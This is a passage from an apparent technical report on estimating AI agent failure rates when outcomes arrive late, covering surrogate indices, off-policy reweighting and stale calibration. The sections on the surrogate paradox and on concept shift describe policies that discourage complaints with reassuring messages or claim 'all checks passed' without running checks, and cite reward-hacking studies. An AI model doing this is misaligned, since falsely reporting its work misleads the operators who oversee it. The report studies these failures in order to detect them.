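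In the table below, the old policy's figures match the example month, and customers complain less often about the new policy.

| | Old episodes | Old failures | Failure rate (h) | New episodes | Predicted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint within a week | 5,000 | 1,050 | 21% | 3,000 | 630 |
| No complaint | 95,000 | 950 | 1% | 97,000 | 970 |
| All | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2% | 100,000 | 1,600 |

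The index gives an estimated failure rate of 1.6% for the new policy. With several signals, a regression of outcomes on all of them replaces the two failure rates.

The index can compare policies very precisely. If the operator estimates h from 1,000 evenly drawn audits of the old policy, the predicted improvement of 0.4 points has a standard error of about 0.12. Auditing 1,000 episodes of each policy and waiting 90 days would give a standard error of 0.59. The index is more precise because it counts only the difference in complaints, which the operator knows almost exactly, and assumes that nothing else about failures has changed. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, warn that such narrow intervals leave out any error in that assumption.

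### Surrogacy and comparability

The assumption has two parts. Let S be the early signals, X the features recorded when the episode ends, and V the policy.

*Surrogacy* means that once S and X are known, the policy has no further effect on the outcome:

P(Y = 1 | S, X, V) = P(Y = 1 | S, X).

*Comparability* means that the link between signals and outcome is the same in both sets of data:

P(Y = 1 | S, X, old data) = P(Y = 1 | S, X, new data).

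Surrogacy fails if the new policy makes mistakes that customers take longer to notice. Comparability fails if, say, a new complaints form attracts trivial complaints, even if the policy stays the same. The operator can credit the policy with the improvement only if the two policies also had similar tasks, ideally because tasks were assigned at random.

An operator cannot test surrogacy on a new policy whose outcomes are missing, but can test it on earlier policies by fitting h to one version and checking its predictions for the next once those outcomes are complete. In a later version of their paper, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) did something similar with a job-training experiment at four sites in California. They set aside the long-term outcomes from one site, Riverside, and predicted the programme's effect there from an index fitted at the other three. Their prediction from six quarters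 of early results was close to the effect on average employment over nine years, and its standard error was 35% smaller. This is encouraging, but the programme was not designed to raise the index.

Surrogacy is especially doubtful if the system keeps acting after the signal arrives, like the simulated produce buyer that makes decisions for 90 days. Two policies can do equally well in the first week and very differently afterwards. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (Nam, Nie and colleagues, 2024) uses a weaker condition, that the same early history leads to the same expected later results under the old and new policies. In simulations of HIV and sepsis treatment, the researchers could tell from the first 10% of the treatment period whether a new policy would do better than the old one, even though the condition may not have held exactly.

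### The surrogate paradox

Three different policies could produce the same fall in complaints.

| | Better work | Complaints discouraged | Complaints discouraged, worse work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Failures after a complaint | 630 | 630 | 630 |
| Failures without a complaint | 970 | 1,370 | 1,870 |
| Failures predicted by the index | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| True failures | 1,600 | 2,000 | 2,500 |

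In the middle column, the policy does the same work as before but ends each episode with a reassuring message, which stops a random 2,000 of the 5,000 customers from complaining. Of those 2,000 episodes, 420 still fail, so the true failure rate stays at 2%. The policy has no effect on outcomes, but surrogacy still fails because mistakes in the work, which the operator hasn't measured, cause both complaints and failures. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) makes the general point that an unmeasured common cause can break surrogacy even when the policy affects the outcome only through the signals.

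The last column shows the *surrogate paradox*, in which a change improves the signal but makes the outcome worse. The signal still correlates with the outcome, since 21% of episodes with a complaint fail, compared with 1.9% of those without one. A strong correlation therefore doesn't rule out the paradox, even when the operator measures that correlation under the new policy.

Such reversals have happened on online platforms. Sigerson and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that removed some quality terms, including those against clickbait, from the ranking of posts for a random group of users. The group was more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. Milder failures have happened in medicine. The US drug regulator approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it reduced plaque in the brain, but according to Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience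 Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, later results showed no effect on how patients fared.

Reversals seem to be rare for ordinary product changes. Sigerson and colleagues collected the views of 26 experts from platforms and universities, who mostly agreed on this. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months 95% of the time. But people had designed those changes, usually for reasons other than moving one particular signal.

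Optimising a policy on the signal makes the paradox more likely. In the example, training on the index would reward each avoided complaint a fifth as much as an avoided failure, whether the policy did better work or discouraged the customer from complaining. The old data contain few discouraged complaints, so h does not reflect them. The policy tries many variations during training, which reinforces whatever lowers complaints most easily, and that may well be sending the reassuring message. One of the experts gave a similar example, in which engagement after 7 days has predicted engagement after 60. A team can raise the early figure by sending a notification every 7 days, but then the old relationship no longer holds.

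Before relying on an index, the operator can calculate how large a change in h would reverse the conclusion. The new policy is no better than the old one if its episodes without complaints fail at a rate of 1.41% instead of 1%. This margin is small, because an estimate of 1% from 1,000 old audits has a standard error of 0.32 percentage points. Hsiao and colleagues extend this calculation to signals with many values. They generate many possible links between signal and outcome, all within a chosen distance of the old one, and count how often the treatment is harmful.

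### Correcting the index with audits

An operator who can wait for audits of the new policy doesn't need to assume surrogacy or comparability. The early signals become extra inputs to the predictor, and h replaces f in the corrected estimate, so the audits correct any bias in h on average. Suppose the new policy discourages complaints and does worse work, and the operator audits 1% of its episodes. Among episodes without complaints, the audits find 18.7 failures on average, while h predicts 9.7 for the same audited episodes. Multiplying the difference of 9 by the audit weight of 100 adds 900 failures to the predicted 1,600, which gives the correct total of 2,500.

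The early signal now affects only the precision of the estimate. In the old data, complaints explain about 10% of the variance in outcomes, roughly twice as much as the original scores, so using them would reduce the number of audits needed by about 10%. If the operator waits a week before drawing the audit sample, complaints can also help determine which episodes to audit. Under the Neyman rule, episodes with a complaint would be about four times as likely to be audited as the others. For the old policy, this would lower the standard error from 382 failures with the best split by flag to 363.

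The correction still takes 90 days, but failures that surface earlier give some warning. If 40% of failures surface within 30 days, the audits of episodes without complaints would have found about 7.5 failures by then, compared with the 3.9 that the index predicts. But even if the index were right, seven or more would turn up by chance in about one month in ten. An early decision therefore still depends heavily on surrogacy and comparability.

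### Partial outcomes at Spotify

The audio service Spotify wanted to recommend podcasts that people would keep listening to for 60 days, but it had no 60-day results for new shows. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, used each listener's activity as it arrived, day by day. (A *bandit* algorithm repeatedly chooses among options and learns only about the ones it picks.)

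The method uses older shows with complete 60-day records to estimate the average pattern of listening, how much shows differ, and how closely early days predict later ones. These estimates give a starting normal distribution for any new show, which the method updates as each day's data arrive. To choose a recommendation, it randomly draws a value for each show's expected 60-day result from the current distributions and picks the show with the highest value. Because the draws are random, shows with uncertain estimates still get recommended sometimes.

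The method tracks how much the early signal leaves unknown, which a plain surrogate index does not do. Suppose the correlation between shows' average early and final results is 0.8. Even with unlimited early data, the standard deviation of the belief about a show's final result falls only to √(1 − 0.8²), or 60%, of its starting value.

In simulations with 200 real shows, the method did only slightly worse than an ideal version that received all 60 days of data immediately. An algorithm that judged shows by whether listeners came back on the second day did badly. Spotify then ran a two-month randomised test on a service with hundreds of millions of users. The control group's system learned about a show only from listeners who had discovered it at least 60 days earlier.

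| Change per recommendation shown | New shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| Days of listening over 60 days | Over +50% | +7% |
| Minutes of listening over 60 days | Over +50% | Over +10% |
| Shows tried for the first time | Nearly +30% | Slightly lower |

The tested version always ranked shows by their expected result, so these gains came from using partial outcomes and not from deliberate exploration.

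The method assumes that new shows resemble random draws from the same population as the old ones. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the starting beliefs with uninformative ones in a simulation, the method did no better than waiting for complete outcomes. The need for informative starting beliefs would be a serious obstacle for the operator in the example, who has released only four policies and has complete outcomes for just the first days of one. Spotify learned its starting beliefs from 200 shows, typically with thousands of listeners each.

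### Early signals in old records

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new policy would perform from records of an old one. The usual method weights each recorded outcome by a policy ratio, which is the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the old policy's. These ratios can vary widely and make the estimate noisy. *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the probability of the early signals under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. In the complaint example, the weight is 3/5 for an episode with a complaint and 97/95 for one without. The weighted number of old failures is 1,050 × 3/5 + 950 × 97/95 = 1,600, the same as the surrogate index.

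Saito and colleagues relax the surrogacy assumption by splitting the expected outcome into a part that the signals explain and a part that also depends on the action. They estimate the second part with a prediction model. The combined estimate is unbiased if surrogacy holds, or if the model correctly predicts the difference in outcome between any two actions that lead to the same signals.

They tested this on a music streaming service, with about four million users and three recommendation policies. The early signals were clicks, likes and streams after one week, and the final outcome was streams in week three. The method had the smallest squared error for all three policies. The error was 9% to 15% larger for the next-best method, which used policy ratios and a prediction model but no early signals, and 11% to 19% larger for the surrogate approach. In simulations with 1,000 records that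 partly violated surrogacy, the new method's squared error was 71% below the surrogate approach's. These gains depend on comparability, which a seasonal change in taste would break. The two weeks between signal and outcome are also much shorter than the operator's 83 days.

Takehi, Asami and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward*, go on to train a policy from records in which only some final outcomes are known. For each old episode, they calculate

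f_new + w [(h − f) + A (Y − h) / p].

Here f is the outcome predicted from the task and the action, and f_new is the average of f over the actions the new policy might take. The prediction h also uses the early signals, and w is the policy ratio. If the outcome is known, the last term corrects h, as in an audit. The resulting training updates are correct on average without surrogacy, provided that the old policy sometimes took each possible action and outcomes are missing at random with known probabilities. The signals reduce the variance only if h is closer than f to the true expected outcome.

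In simulations with different shares of known outcomes, the method always produced better policies with early signals than without them. Training on the signals alone fell behind as the number of records grew. When few final outcomes were known, giving the signals some extra weight as goals improved even the final outcome, because the reduction in noise outweighed the bias. The method also beat the alternatives on data from a short-video service, with 1,000 training records and 20% of outcomes known. Takehi and colleagues present the gains as curves, without a headline percentage. The video test was fairly easy, since they calculated two of the four signals from the final outcome, and the measure of success gave the signals a weight of 30%.

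Both methods take all their final outcomes from an old policy. If version 4 does something that earlier versions never did, neither the early signals nor the old outcomes show how that new behavior will turn out.

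## Reusing audits of an old policy to judge a new one

Audits of an old policy are still informative about a new one if the new policy does the same kinds of things in different proportions. Suppose the example month's audits are complete, and the operator has since released a policy that does riskier work. The rule now flags 30% of episodes instead of 10%, and none of the new episodes' outcomes have arrived. In this simple case of off-policy evaluation, if routine episodes still fail 1% of the time and flagged episodes still fail 11% of the time, the new policy's failure rate is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 11% = 4%.

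### Two weights on every audit

Let π_old(a | x) be the probability that the old policy does a when it receives task x, and π_new(a | x) the same probability for the new policy. Let q(x, a) be the failure rate that results. The new policy's failure rate on task x is a sum over everything it might do:

Σ π_new(a | x) q(x, a)
= Σ π_old(a | x) [π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x)] q(x, a).

The second line is an average over what the old policy does, with each outcome multiplied by the policy ratio

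w = π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x).

If the new policy takes an action three times as often as the old one, each outcome of that action under the old policy counts three times. These ratios of new to old frequency average 1 over the old policy's episodes.

The second line divides by π_old, so it requires *overlap*, meaning the old policy must sometimes do everything the new one might do. It also requires that tasks and their consequences stay the same. The next section covers changes in either, which no policy ratio can correct.

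An old audit therefore carries two weights. The audit weight makes it represent the unaudited episodes of its month, and the policy ratio makes that month represent the new policy. The estimated number of failures that the new policy would have had is

Σ A w Y / p.

In the example, the flag takes the place of the action.

| | Routine | Flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of old episodes | 90% | 10% | 100% |
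| Share of new episodes | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Policy ratio | 0.78 | 3 | – |
| Audit weight | 200 | 18 | – |
| Combined weight | 156 | 55 | – |
| Failures that the audits find | 4.5 | 60.5 | 65 |
| Estimated failures | 700 | 3,300 | 4,000 |

The standard error is 528 failures, or 13% of the estimate, compared with 22% for the old policy's own failure rate. The old audits happen to suit the new policy better, because more than half were of flagged episodes. The 65 failures are now worth 55 equally weighted ones instead of 20. If the new policy instead had only 3% of its episodes flagged, the same 65 failures would be worth 8.

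The corrected estimate needs the policy ratio as well as the audit weights. The new policy's scores average 2.75%. With audit weights alone, the old residuals average 0.75 points, and adding them gives 3.5%. With both weights, they average 1.25 points, which gives the correct 4%. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) proves that, in general, the bias from omitting policy ratios equals the difference between the predictor's average error on old and on new episodes. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) derives reweighted estimators for shifts in recorded features, including estimators of how many failures a classifier detects.

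Weighting by the flag requires a stronger assumption than the derivation above: that flagged episodes fail equally often under both policies, even if the policies act differently in them. Weighting by ratios of action probabilities assumes only that the same action has the same consequences under both policies. However, exact ratios rarely work in long episodes, even though they can be calculated from the probabilities a language model computes for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes.

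### Ratios over long episodes

The probability of a whole episode is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the policy ratio is a product as well:

w = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T.

Each r averages 1 under the old policy, but the product varies more with every step. Let m be the second moment of r, the average of r². If m is the same at every step, regardless of the earlier steps, the second moment of w is m^T. The effective sample size of n audits with equal audit weights is then about n / m^T. The table uses m = 1.05.

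| Steps | Second moment of w | What 1,000 audits are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 614 |
| 50 | 11 | 87 |
| 100 | 131 | 8 |
| 200 | 17,300 | 0.06 |

At a failure rate of 4%, eight audits would find 0.3 failures on average. Yet a second moment of 1.05 corresponds to only a modest change in behaviour. If the old policy chose evenly between two options at each step, the new policy would pick the first option 61% of the time. The ratio is 1.22 for the first option and 0.78 for the second. Multiplying these ratios over an old episode with 50 choices of each gives a total of only 0.08. Most of the weight goes to the few old episodes in which the old policy happened to favour the first option.

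*VESPO* (2026), a paper on training language models with responses from earlier versions, notes the same exponential growth when each token is a step. Some training methods avoid it by taking the T-th root of the ratio, but this removes the way differences build up with length. At an average ratio of 1.02 per step, the true weight is 1.2 after 10 steps and 7.2 after 100, but the T-th root is 1.02 in both cases.

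The second moment can overstate how many audits are needed, because a few extreme ratios dominate it. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that in a fairly general setting the required sample is about exp(D), where D is the average of log w under the new policy (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out that exp(D) never exceeds the second moment and can be far smaller. For the two-option policy it is about 12 after 100 steps, so 1,000 audits may be enough. But the 2015 paper's error bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as many audits. After 500 steps, exp(D) is about 300,000.

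Researchers in reinforcement learning call this the curse of horizon. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) replaces the product with a single ratio that compares how often each policy visits each state. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) adds predictions of later results, which reduces the bias if either the ratios or the predictions are accurate. State ratios suit systems that return to the same states under unchanging rules. *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) shows that when the rules vary over time, off-policy evaluation is feasible only for policies that are similar. For a system that writes a long plan, the state is everything it has written so far, which almost never recurs, so state ratios probably help little.

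### Taming the ratios

Every way of reducing the variance introduces bias or requires an assumption. One way is to self-normalise the ratios by dividing each by their sum, as the Hájek estimator does with audit weights. In the two-option example with 500 steps, the ratios of 1,000 old episodes would typically average about 0.05, although their expected value is 1. Without self-normalising, the estimated failure rate would usually be far too low and occasionally enormous. Self-normalising corrects the scale, but one or two episodes then largely determine the estimate.

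*Clipping* the ratios at 10 in the 100-step version raises the effective sample size from 8 to about 120. The clipped ratios average 0.62, so a failure rate of 4% would be estimated as about 2.5% if all kinds of episode failed equally often. *Flattening* raises each ratio to a power between 0 and 1. Taking square roots and then self-normalising gives the 1,000 audits an effective sample size of 280, but the result estimates the failure rate of a policy that picks the first option 56% of the time instead of the new policy's 61%.

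The corrected estimate with both weights is doubly robust, so in theory it works if either the scores or the ratios are right. Xiang and colleagues show that in practice, weak overlap can disable the correction. When the ratios in a sample average close to zero, the weighted residual does too, and the estimate is close to the uncorrected average score. In rare samples, a huge ratio makes the correction far too large.

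The remaining option is to compare the policies by something coarser than their exact actions, as the flag does. Xiang and colleagues use *embeddings*, lists of numbers that place similar texts near one another. They weight the labelled old responses to match the new responses as closely as possible in embedding space. This requires no token probabilities. They tested the method on human comparisons between chatbots, using labels on other models' answers to estimate how often people prefer one model's answers. With GPT-4 as the new policy and a weighted combination of small language models as the predictor, the average errors were as follows.

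| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Estimated policy ratios alone | 0.414 |
| Estimated policy ratios with predictions | 0.088 |
| Predictions with unweighted residuals | 0.086 |
| Predictions with embedding weights | 0.049 |

The true probabilities were unavailable, so a classifier estimated the policy ratios here, and exact ratios might have done better. On a second benchmark, with answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and people as the new policy, weighting the residuals reduced the error from 0.105 to 0.071, but this gain was smaller than the variation between repetitions.

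Embedding weights rely on the predictor making similar errors on similar texts. This could fail if a small change, such as one wrong digit in a plan, decides the outcome. The guaranteed accuracy also improves slowly with more labels. If the embeddings effectively have five dimensions, halving the error bound takes 32 times as many labels.

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) avoids ratios by training a model of the environment on old episodes and simulating the new policy in it. The estimate depends on how accurately that model predicts the environment's response to actions that are rare in those episodes.

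If new episodes are available, the operator can also average their calibrated scores. In the example, a calibration map fitted to the old audits gives scores of 1% and 11%, so the average over the new episodes is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 11% = 4%. This equals the reweighted estimate because both methods take the failure rate in each group from old audits and the group sizes from new episodes. Both also assume that those failure rates have not changed.

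### Causal Judge Evaluation

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan compared exact ratios with fresh scored responses on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. The old policy was Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model. Four new policies answered the same prompts: a copy of the old one with a different random seed, the same model with different instructions, a 405-billion-parameter model, and a policy designed to give confusing, low-quality answers. GPT-5 supplied the true grades, and a much cheaper model supplied the scores.

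The raw policy ratios were almost useless, so the researchers *stabilised* them by fitting rising and falling isotonic steps to the ratios as a function of the score, then combining the fits. *Coverage* in the table below is the share of the old policy's responses that would be typical of the new one.

| New policy | Effective sample size, raw | Effective sample size, stabilised | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
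| Copy of the old policy | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Different instructions | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Deliberately unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

Landesberg and Narayan expected stabilising to make the old responses usable. They then measured the percentage of policy pairs each method ranked correctly, averaged over 500 to 5,000 prompts and different shares of labelled answers. Guessing would rank 50% of pairs correctly.

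| Method | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Raw ratios, self-normalised | 38.3% |
| Stabilised ratios | 47.1% |
| Stabilised ratios with predictions | 94.1% |
| Fresh responses, raw scores | 90.9% |
| Fresh responses, calibrated scores | 94.4% |

A high effective sample size did not help because it measures only how equal the weights are. If every weight were 1, the effective sample size would be 100%, but every new policy's estimate would equal the old policy's average. At 95%, the weights vary by only about 22% around their mean, so they barely help distinguish one policy from another.

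The researchers explain the failure with a lower bound on the standard error. Take any group of responses that makes up a share α of the new policy's output and a share β of the old policy's. The policy ratio, counted as zero outside the group, averages α over the old responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its square must then average at least α²/β. If outcomes within the group have a standard deviation of at least σ, a weighted estimate from n old outcomes has a standard error of at least

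σ α / √(β n).

Suppose 90% of the new policy's episodes are of a kind that made up 1% of the old ones. A thousand audits drawn evenly from the old episodes are then no more precise than about 12 new audits of that kind. Stabilising the weights can improve on this precision only by introducing bias.

The full bound has another factor, √(1 + χ²), for differences in proportions within the group, and this factor seems to matter more in their data. Coverage of 19% would only double the standard error (0.9/√0.19 ≈ 2.1), whereas the reported total for the larger model is a factor of 24. Inaccurate probabilities also contribute. The copy's raw effective sample size was 26% when it should have been near 100%, which points to errors in the token probabilities that the hosting service returned. Landesberg and Narayan say they cannot cleanly separate the two causes. But even with exact ratios, coverage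 in a simulation fell from over 80% at 25 tokens to under 1% at 400 for all but the smallest change in policy.

Fresh responses avoid the overlap problem, and even uncalibrated scores ranked the policies well. Calibration mattered more for estimating the level of each policy's score. Excluding the deliberately unhelpful policy, it reduced the typical error from 0.083 to between 0.022 and 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. A map fitted to the old policy's answers had no detectable average error on the copy, the larger model or the model with different instructions, but it overestimated the unhelpful policy's quality by 0.31. The researchers report that this did not change the policy's rank, but an operator with a fixed safety threshold could have approved a bad policy.

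They recommend 50 to 200 labels from each new policy to check for such errors. That is plenty to detect an error of 0.31 in an average grade, but too few to study rare failures, since 200 evenly drawn audits would find only about eight failures at a failure rate of 4%. The operator would also have to wait 90 days for the labels, whereas GPT-5 returned its grades at once.

### Refitting the reward model during training

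The same shift occurs within a single training run. Developers often collect human comparisons of the initial policy's responses, fit a reward model once, and then train the policy against it as the policy moves away from those responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that more comparisons of the initial responses may not solve this.

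The argument depends on the reward model being too simple to match human preferences everywhere. A predictor that must give every episode the same score would learn 2% from unlimited audits of the old policy, although the best single score for the new policy is 4%. Such an estimate is called *inconsistent* because it approaches the wrong answer as the data grow. Weighting the two groups' old audits by 0.78 and 3 gives 4% without new labels. A predictor that can score the groups separately learns 1% and 11% with or without the weights, so it doesn't need them.

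In the actual method, each label compares two responses, and its weight is the product of their two policy ratios. The paper bounds how much worse the refitted reward model can be than the best one of its kind:

excess loss ≤ 4 W R + W C √(2 ln(2/δ) / N).

Here W is the largest possible weight, N is the number of comparisons, C is the largest possible loss, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. R measures how flexible the reward model is and usually shrinks like 1/√N, so offsetting a doubling of W takes about four times as many labels. With full ratios, the bound is useless for long responses. In the two-option example, the largest ratio after 100 steps is over 500 million, and a comparison multiplies two such ratios.

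Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the ratios to the power of 0.001 to flatten them, and also used a formula that limits extreme weights. They refitted the reward model on the original comparisons after every 100,000 training samples. A larger reward model, rather than people, labelled the comparisons and judged the results. The table gives the share of the trained model's answers that this larger model scored higher than reference answers.

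| Task and model | Standard training | Reward model refitted twice |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains are large for summaries and small for the chatbot task, but how much of them comes from the policy ratios is doubtful. A power of 0.001 turns a ratio of one million into 1.014, so most weights were probably close to equal. The method also changes the penalty that keeps the policy near a reference version. Standard training uses the initial policy as the reference, whereas the new method updates the reference at each refit. In a separate test on summaries, standard training scored 59.6%, and updating the reference alone raised this to 67.5%. The full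 method scored 68.6% with one refit and 71.7% with two. Each figure comes from a single run, and in another test, results varied between 70.0% and 74.3% with no clear pattern when only the power changed. The inconsistency argument is sound, but these experiments give only weak evidence that policy ratios fix the problem for language models.

### How offline comparisons mislead

An operator can draw the wrong conclusion from old records even when episodes are short and the probabilities are known. In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) propose a series of checks for bandit algorithms whose final outcome arrives weeks later. They work at Thumbtack, an online marketplace that uses such an algorithm to choose which notification to send each user.

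One check is how often the old and new policies choose the same message. If the old policy chose uniformly at random among K messages, a deterministic new policy agrees with it about one time in K. The ratio is K for those records and zero for the rest, so with five messages, 1,000 records give an effective sample size of about 200. That may be too small to detect a small improvement.

For this reason, narrow intervals deserve suspicion, and choosing the method with the narrowest one can be a mistake. On public click records from the fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN, the true click rate of the policy under test was 0.420%. A model that predicted clicks without weighting gave a 95% interval from 0.438% to 0.474%, which excludes the true rate. The intervals from weighted estimates were about 20 times as wide and contained the true rate.

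Another error is to compare rewards only by the policies they eventually produce. Lee and colleagues simulated two rewards that both favoured the best message, one visible on every event and the other on 10% of events. After training on the full set of records, the two policies were equally good. When the algorithm learned step by step, the policy trained on the frequent reward led by 50 percentage points before the two converged. Audits that cover 1% of episodes could slow training in the same way, even if they are unbiased.

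Operators should compare a new policy with the best earlier version, since almost any trained policy will beat a weak baseline. In a simulation where every user responded alike, a policy that personalised its messages still beat random choice by 11.6%. It had only learned which message worked best overall, and it did no better than sending that message to everyone.

The researchers also found signs of the surrogate paradox at Thumbtack. For individual users, a same-day signal agreed with later conversions, but the messages that scored best on it tended to convert worst (rank correlation of about −0.8). That figure comes from only five messages, so it is a reason to investigate, not proof. An operator can check for the same problem by comparing average scores with average outcomes across policy versions, although four versions would give even weaker evidence.

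Lee and colleagues use these checks to reject bad candidates with little effort, and rely on a live test for confirmation. In a later test at Thumbtack, the reward they had chosen did not raise conversions overall. They attribute this to the messages being nearly the same for the users who produced most conversions.

### When to generate fresh episodes

For most language-model systems, fresh episodes are the better choice. They cost little compared with true outcomes, and a policy already in service produces them anyway. The operator can score them with a map calibrated on old audits and immediately draw a random sample for audit, which starts the 90-day wait. Until those audits finish, the estimate depends on the old failure rates within each group.

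Exact policy ratios are worth considering when fresh episodes are expensive or dangerous and each episode contains only a few recorded choices, such as whether to ask for human approval. Landesberg and Narayan suggest default limits of at least 70% for coverage and at least 30% for effective sample size, measured before any stabilising, which can hide a low value. In a 100-step episode with two options per step, the 30% limit allows the probability of choosing one option to shift from 50% to about 55% at each step, but it allows much larger changes when there is only a single choice.

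An operator who expects to reuse audits can record the probability of each important choice and keep some randomness in the old policy. If the old policy takes each of five options at least 4% of the time, no ratio for that choice can exceed 25. However, this randomness means the policy sometimes takes an option with a lower estimated value, which may be unacceptable where a mistake is serious. If the new policy does things that the old one almost never did, the operator has to audit the new policy's episodes and wait for the outcomes.

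## Detecting and limiting stale calibration

Reweighting the old audits gave an estimated failure rate of 4% for the new policy, assuming that routine episodes still fail 1% of the time and flagged ones 11%. If the new policy's routine episodes actually fail 3% of the time, the true rate is 0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 11% = 5.4%. The reweighted estimate stays at 4% because every outcome in it comes from the old policy.

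### Two kinds of shift

The failure rate has risen from 2% to 5.4% because the mix of episodes has changed, and so have the outcomes of episodes that look the same. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (Huang, Ma and Michailidis, 2026) calls a change in the mix *covariate shift* and a change in the link between inputs and outcomes *concept shift*. The table gives the overall failure rate with and without each shift.

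| | Routine episodes fail 1% of the time | Routine episodes fail 3% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of episodes flagged | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| 30% of episodes flagged | 4.0% | 5.4% |

An overall failure rate near 4% could come from a new mix of groups alone or from concept shift alone, so the operator has to look at each group's failure rate to tell them apart. Policy ratios, or calibrated scores of fresh episodes, correct for a new mix, but no calculation on old outcomes can correct for concept shift.

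Awad and Sengar use the names "virtual" and "real" drift, and remark that virtual drift may need no response because it doesn't move a classifier's decision boundary. That reasoning doesn't apply to failure rates, since the new mix alone doubles the rate in the table.

Calibration can fail even if the tasks stay the same. Landesberg and Narayan point out that a new policy may answer the same prompts in a style that the judge overrates.

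### Why training tends to cause concept shift

Training a policy against a predictor lowers its scores in whatever way is easiest. Suppose a more detailed predictor has learned that routine episodes rarely fail when they end with a statement that all checks passed. The old policy wrote this statement in 80% of routine episodes, always after running the checks, and 0.5% of those episodes failed. It ran no checks in the other 20%, and 3% of those failed, so the average failure rate was 1%. Training now rewards the statement whether or not the checks were run. A policy that always writes it and never runs a check gets a score of 0.5% on every routine episode, while its routine failure rate rises to 3%.

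If the record had included whether the checks ran, the same change would have been a covariate shift, and the old failure rates would have predicted it. Logging more features therefore helps, but only with shortcuts that someone anticipated and logged.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the problem by splitting a learned reward into a true part and a spurious part. If the two parts are correlated in the training data, the reward looks predictive. If they later stop being correlated, optimising the reward can lower the true acceptance rate, and the paper constructs a small example where it does. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines *overoptimisation* as the stage at which true reward falls as predicted reward rises, as also happens with the skipped checks.

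Using scores only to choose among the old policy's plans is safer than using them to train the policy. If the old policy writes ten plans for a task and the operator keeps the one with the lowest score, that plan is still a random draw from the old policy's plans for that task with that score. A calibration map that is correct for each task therefore stays correct. Training removes this protection because it changes how the policy writes plans. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the outputs favoured by training may have been rare or absent in the reward model's training data.

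In one case from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), the reward model had accidentally learned to give apologies high scores, and the policy exploited this until training collapsed. Overall results can hide such problems. In *CriticHack*'s (2026) robot training, task success rose while one specific failure became more common. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gap between predicted and true reward grows as optimisation gets stronger. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows this growth, but each round helps less than the last.

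### Outcomes that arrive after the next release

Leading developers now release new models within months of their previous ones. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Claude Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. Even if no other version came out in those 153 days, only episodes from Fable 5's first 63 days had complete 90-day outcomes when Fable 5.2 arrived.

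OpenAI's interval was shorter. The news site QbitAI reported a benchmark record by GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The 90-day outcomes of episodes from September are due between 30 November and 29 December, too late to use in choosing a successor.

### Pooling months of audits

An operator with few labels may want to average several months of audits. This reduces the noise but brings in older outcomes. Suppose that the failure rate rises by d points a month, and that the newest month with complete outcomes is L months old. If the operator averages the estimates from the k newest complete months, their ages are L, L + 1, and so on up to L + k − 1. The average age is L + (k − 1)/2, so the estimate is too low by

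bias = d (L + (k − 1)/2).

If each month's estimate has variance V and the draws are independent, the average has variance V/k. The expected squared error is therefore

d² (L + (k − 1)/2)² + V/k.

Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero shows that the error is smallest when

k² (L + (k − 1)/2) = V/d².

In the example, a month's standard error is 0.44 points and L is 3. The best k is about 1.2 if the drift is 0.2 points a month and about 4.1 if it is 0.05. The table gives the total error in percentage points, again calculated as the square root of the squared bias plus the variance.

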